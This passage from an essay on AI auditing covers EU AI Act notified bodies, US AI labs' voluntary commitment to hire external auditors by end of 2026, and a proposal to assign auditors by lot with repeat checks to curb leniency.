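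The association again has a commercial interest, but its proposal would also allow authorities to carry out the tests themselves, which would earn the TÜV companies nothing. If authorities commissioned independent organisations instead, much would depend on who selects and pays the tester. The arrangement would resemble Gujarat's reform if the authority did both, and New York's emissions tests if the developer could pick from a list of approved testers.

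The demand covers only new models, so a developer could change its model after the test without having it tested again, unless the law defined which updates count as new models.

### Notified bodies for the AI Act

The AI Act's provisions on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but TÜV SÜD says the designation procedures are still ongoing. Meanwhile, it offers companies its own attestation of conformity. A TÜV company that is a notified body for medical devices is not automatically entitled to issue certificates under the AI Act.

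The shortage is less pressing now that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, but notified bodies still need to be ready before the rules apply. A provider of medical AI must have its product assessed before August 2028, and the notified body must first hire experts, be designated and work through the applications.

The Act's conditions resemble those for German inspection bodies. A notified body must be independent of the provider and its competitors, must not help design the systems it assesses, and may not sell consultancy that endangers its independence. The national authority monitors the body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The authority can also order the body to suspend or withdraw certificates it should not have issued.

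An AI system that has not changed may need a re-audit because its auditor has lost the right to certify. When a notified body's designation is withdrawn, its other certificates stay valid for nine months only if the provider's national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The new body must complete its own assessment within twelve months of the withdrawal.

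This is a sensible rule, and voluntary AI certificates should have one too. It also needs spare capacity among the qualified bodies. If one of only three lost its designation, the other two would have to take on its clients, so an authority might hesitate to withdraw a designation even when it had good reason to.

### Auditors by 31 December

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, they must also form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum standards for these controls are to follow by 31 January 2027, when each company also aims to have an independent board committee review compliance.

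The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The auditor also starts a month before the minimum standards it could measure against are due, which reverses the normal order. The early start could still help if the auditor uses the month to question whether those standards are strict enough.

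Each developer still hires its own auditor and may replace it, so the auditor still has an incentive to please the developer. That incentive could be weakened if the board committee, rather than the managers whose work the auditor examines, chose the auditor, and if dismissing an auditor required a public explanation. Financial auditing uses board committees in a similar way, but the company being audited still pays the auditor.

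### Drawing an AI auditor by lot

The Gujarat reforms could work for AI, at least for the many recruitment tools, credit models and medical systems that ordinary specialists can examine. An authority would keep a list of accredited auditors, draw one for each re-audit and pay them a fixed fee from a fund that all providers pay into. It would also have a second auditor repeat some of the work.

The three measures support one another. Suppose an auditor expects a client to pay 100,000 euros a year for five years, and would lose the contract by reporting a serious fault. Keeping quiet is then worth up to 500,000 euros. If the authority repeats one audit in five, and the repeat finds a concealed fault half the time, the chance of discovery is 10 percent. The penalty that makes silence unprofitable is:

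penalty > gain / (share of audits repeated × chance of finding the fault)

penalty > 500,000 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 5 million euros

A small auditing firm could not pay such a fine and would go bankrupt instead. With random assignment and a central fund, the provider cannot promise the auditor another contract, so the gain falls close to zero and a much smaller penalty is enough. The provider could still offer a bribe or a job, so the repeat checks are still needed.

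Providers will want to reject some auditors, for instance because a firm also advises a competitor. A limited right to do so need not ruin the system. If two of ten listed auditors are lenient, a random draw picks a lenient one 20 percent of the time. If the provider may first strike three names and strikes only strict auditors, the figure rises to 29 percent, compared with the 100 percent it could reach with a free choice.

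Repeating an AI audit is harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions. The second auditor needs the same model version, settings and instructions, which may change within weeks if the model is hosted. Honest auditors can also get different results by chance. If two auditors test a tool that is 90 percent accurate on separate sets of 500 cases, their results will differ by more than 3.7 percentage points about one time in 20. The authority should therefore keep the first auditor's cases and have the second auditor repeat them to check that the results were reported honestly, then test new cases to check that the original ones were selected fairly.

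The authority can also look for suspicious patterns across many audits. If a law required an impact ratio of at least 0.80 and an unusual number of tools scored 0.81, auditors might be improperly helping their clients pass, as Pierce and Snyder suspected of emissions inspectors. But the same pattern could appear if providers adjusted their tools until they just met the limit, which is legal. The authority could distinguish between the two explanations only by repeating the checks.

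### Few experts and closed models

Random assignment is harder for the most capable models because few people can test them. Thousands of trained engineers can inspect a German car, using a brake tester, in half an hour. Few organisations outside the developers can test whether a frontier model can break into computer systems, and those that can may reach no verdict, as Apollo Research's test of GPT-6 Astra showed. Choosing at random among three organisations offers little protection if a developer funds one of them and another hopes for that developer's next contract.

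The specialists also move between employers. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has much the same reason to be lenient as one who hopes for another contract. Waiting periods before such moves would help, but they would shrink the pool of auditors further. Authorities could start by requiring them for the few people who sign the final verdict and let other experts contribute under supervision.

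Auditors also depend on developers for access. A car owner hands over the whole car, and the engineer can do most of the inspection without the manufacturer's help. The developer of a machine learning system decides whether an outside auditor sees the weights, the training records or only the system's outputs, and it supplies the computing power for many tests. A developer that can withdraw this access can put pressure on the auditor even if a public fund pays the fee.

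Some restrictions are justified, since stolen weights could do more damage than a poor audit. The authority could vet a pool of auditors in advance and have them work on the developer's premises or secured computers. It could then draw a name at short notice. Starting the security checks after the draw would give the developer weeks of warning.

European law already contains part of such an arrangement. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and can demand access to the model, including its source code, so the developer neither chooses the examiners nor controls what they may see. The Commission could use the same power to repeat audits commissioned by developers, including those that American companies are about to order. It would need only a few qualified people for occasional repeats, far fewer than for auditing every release itself.
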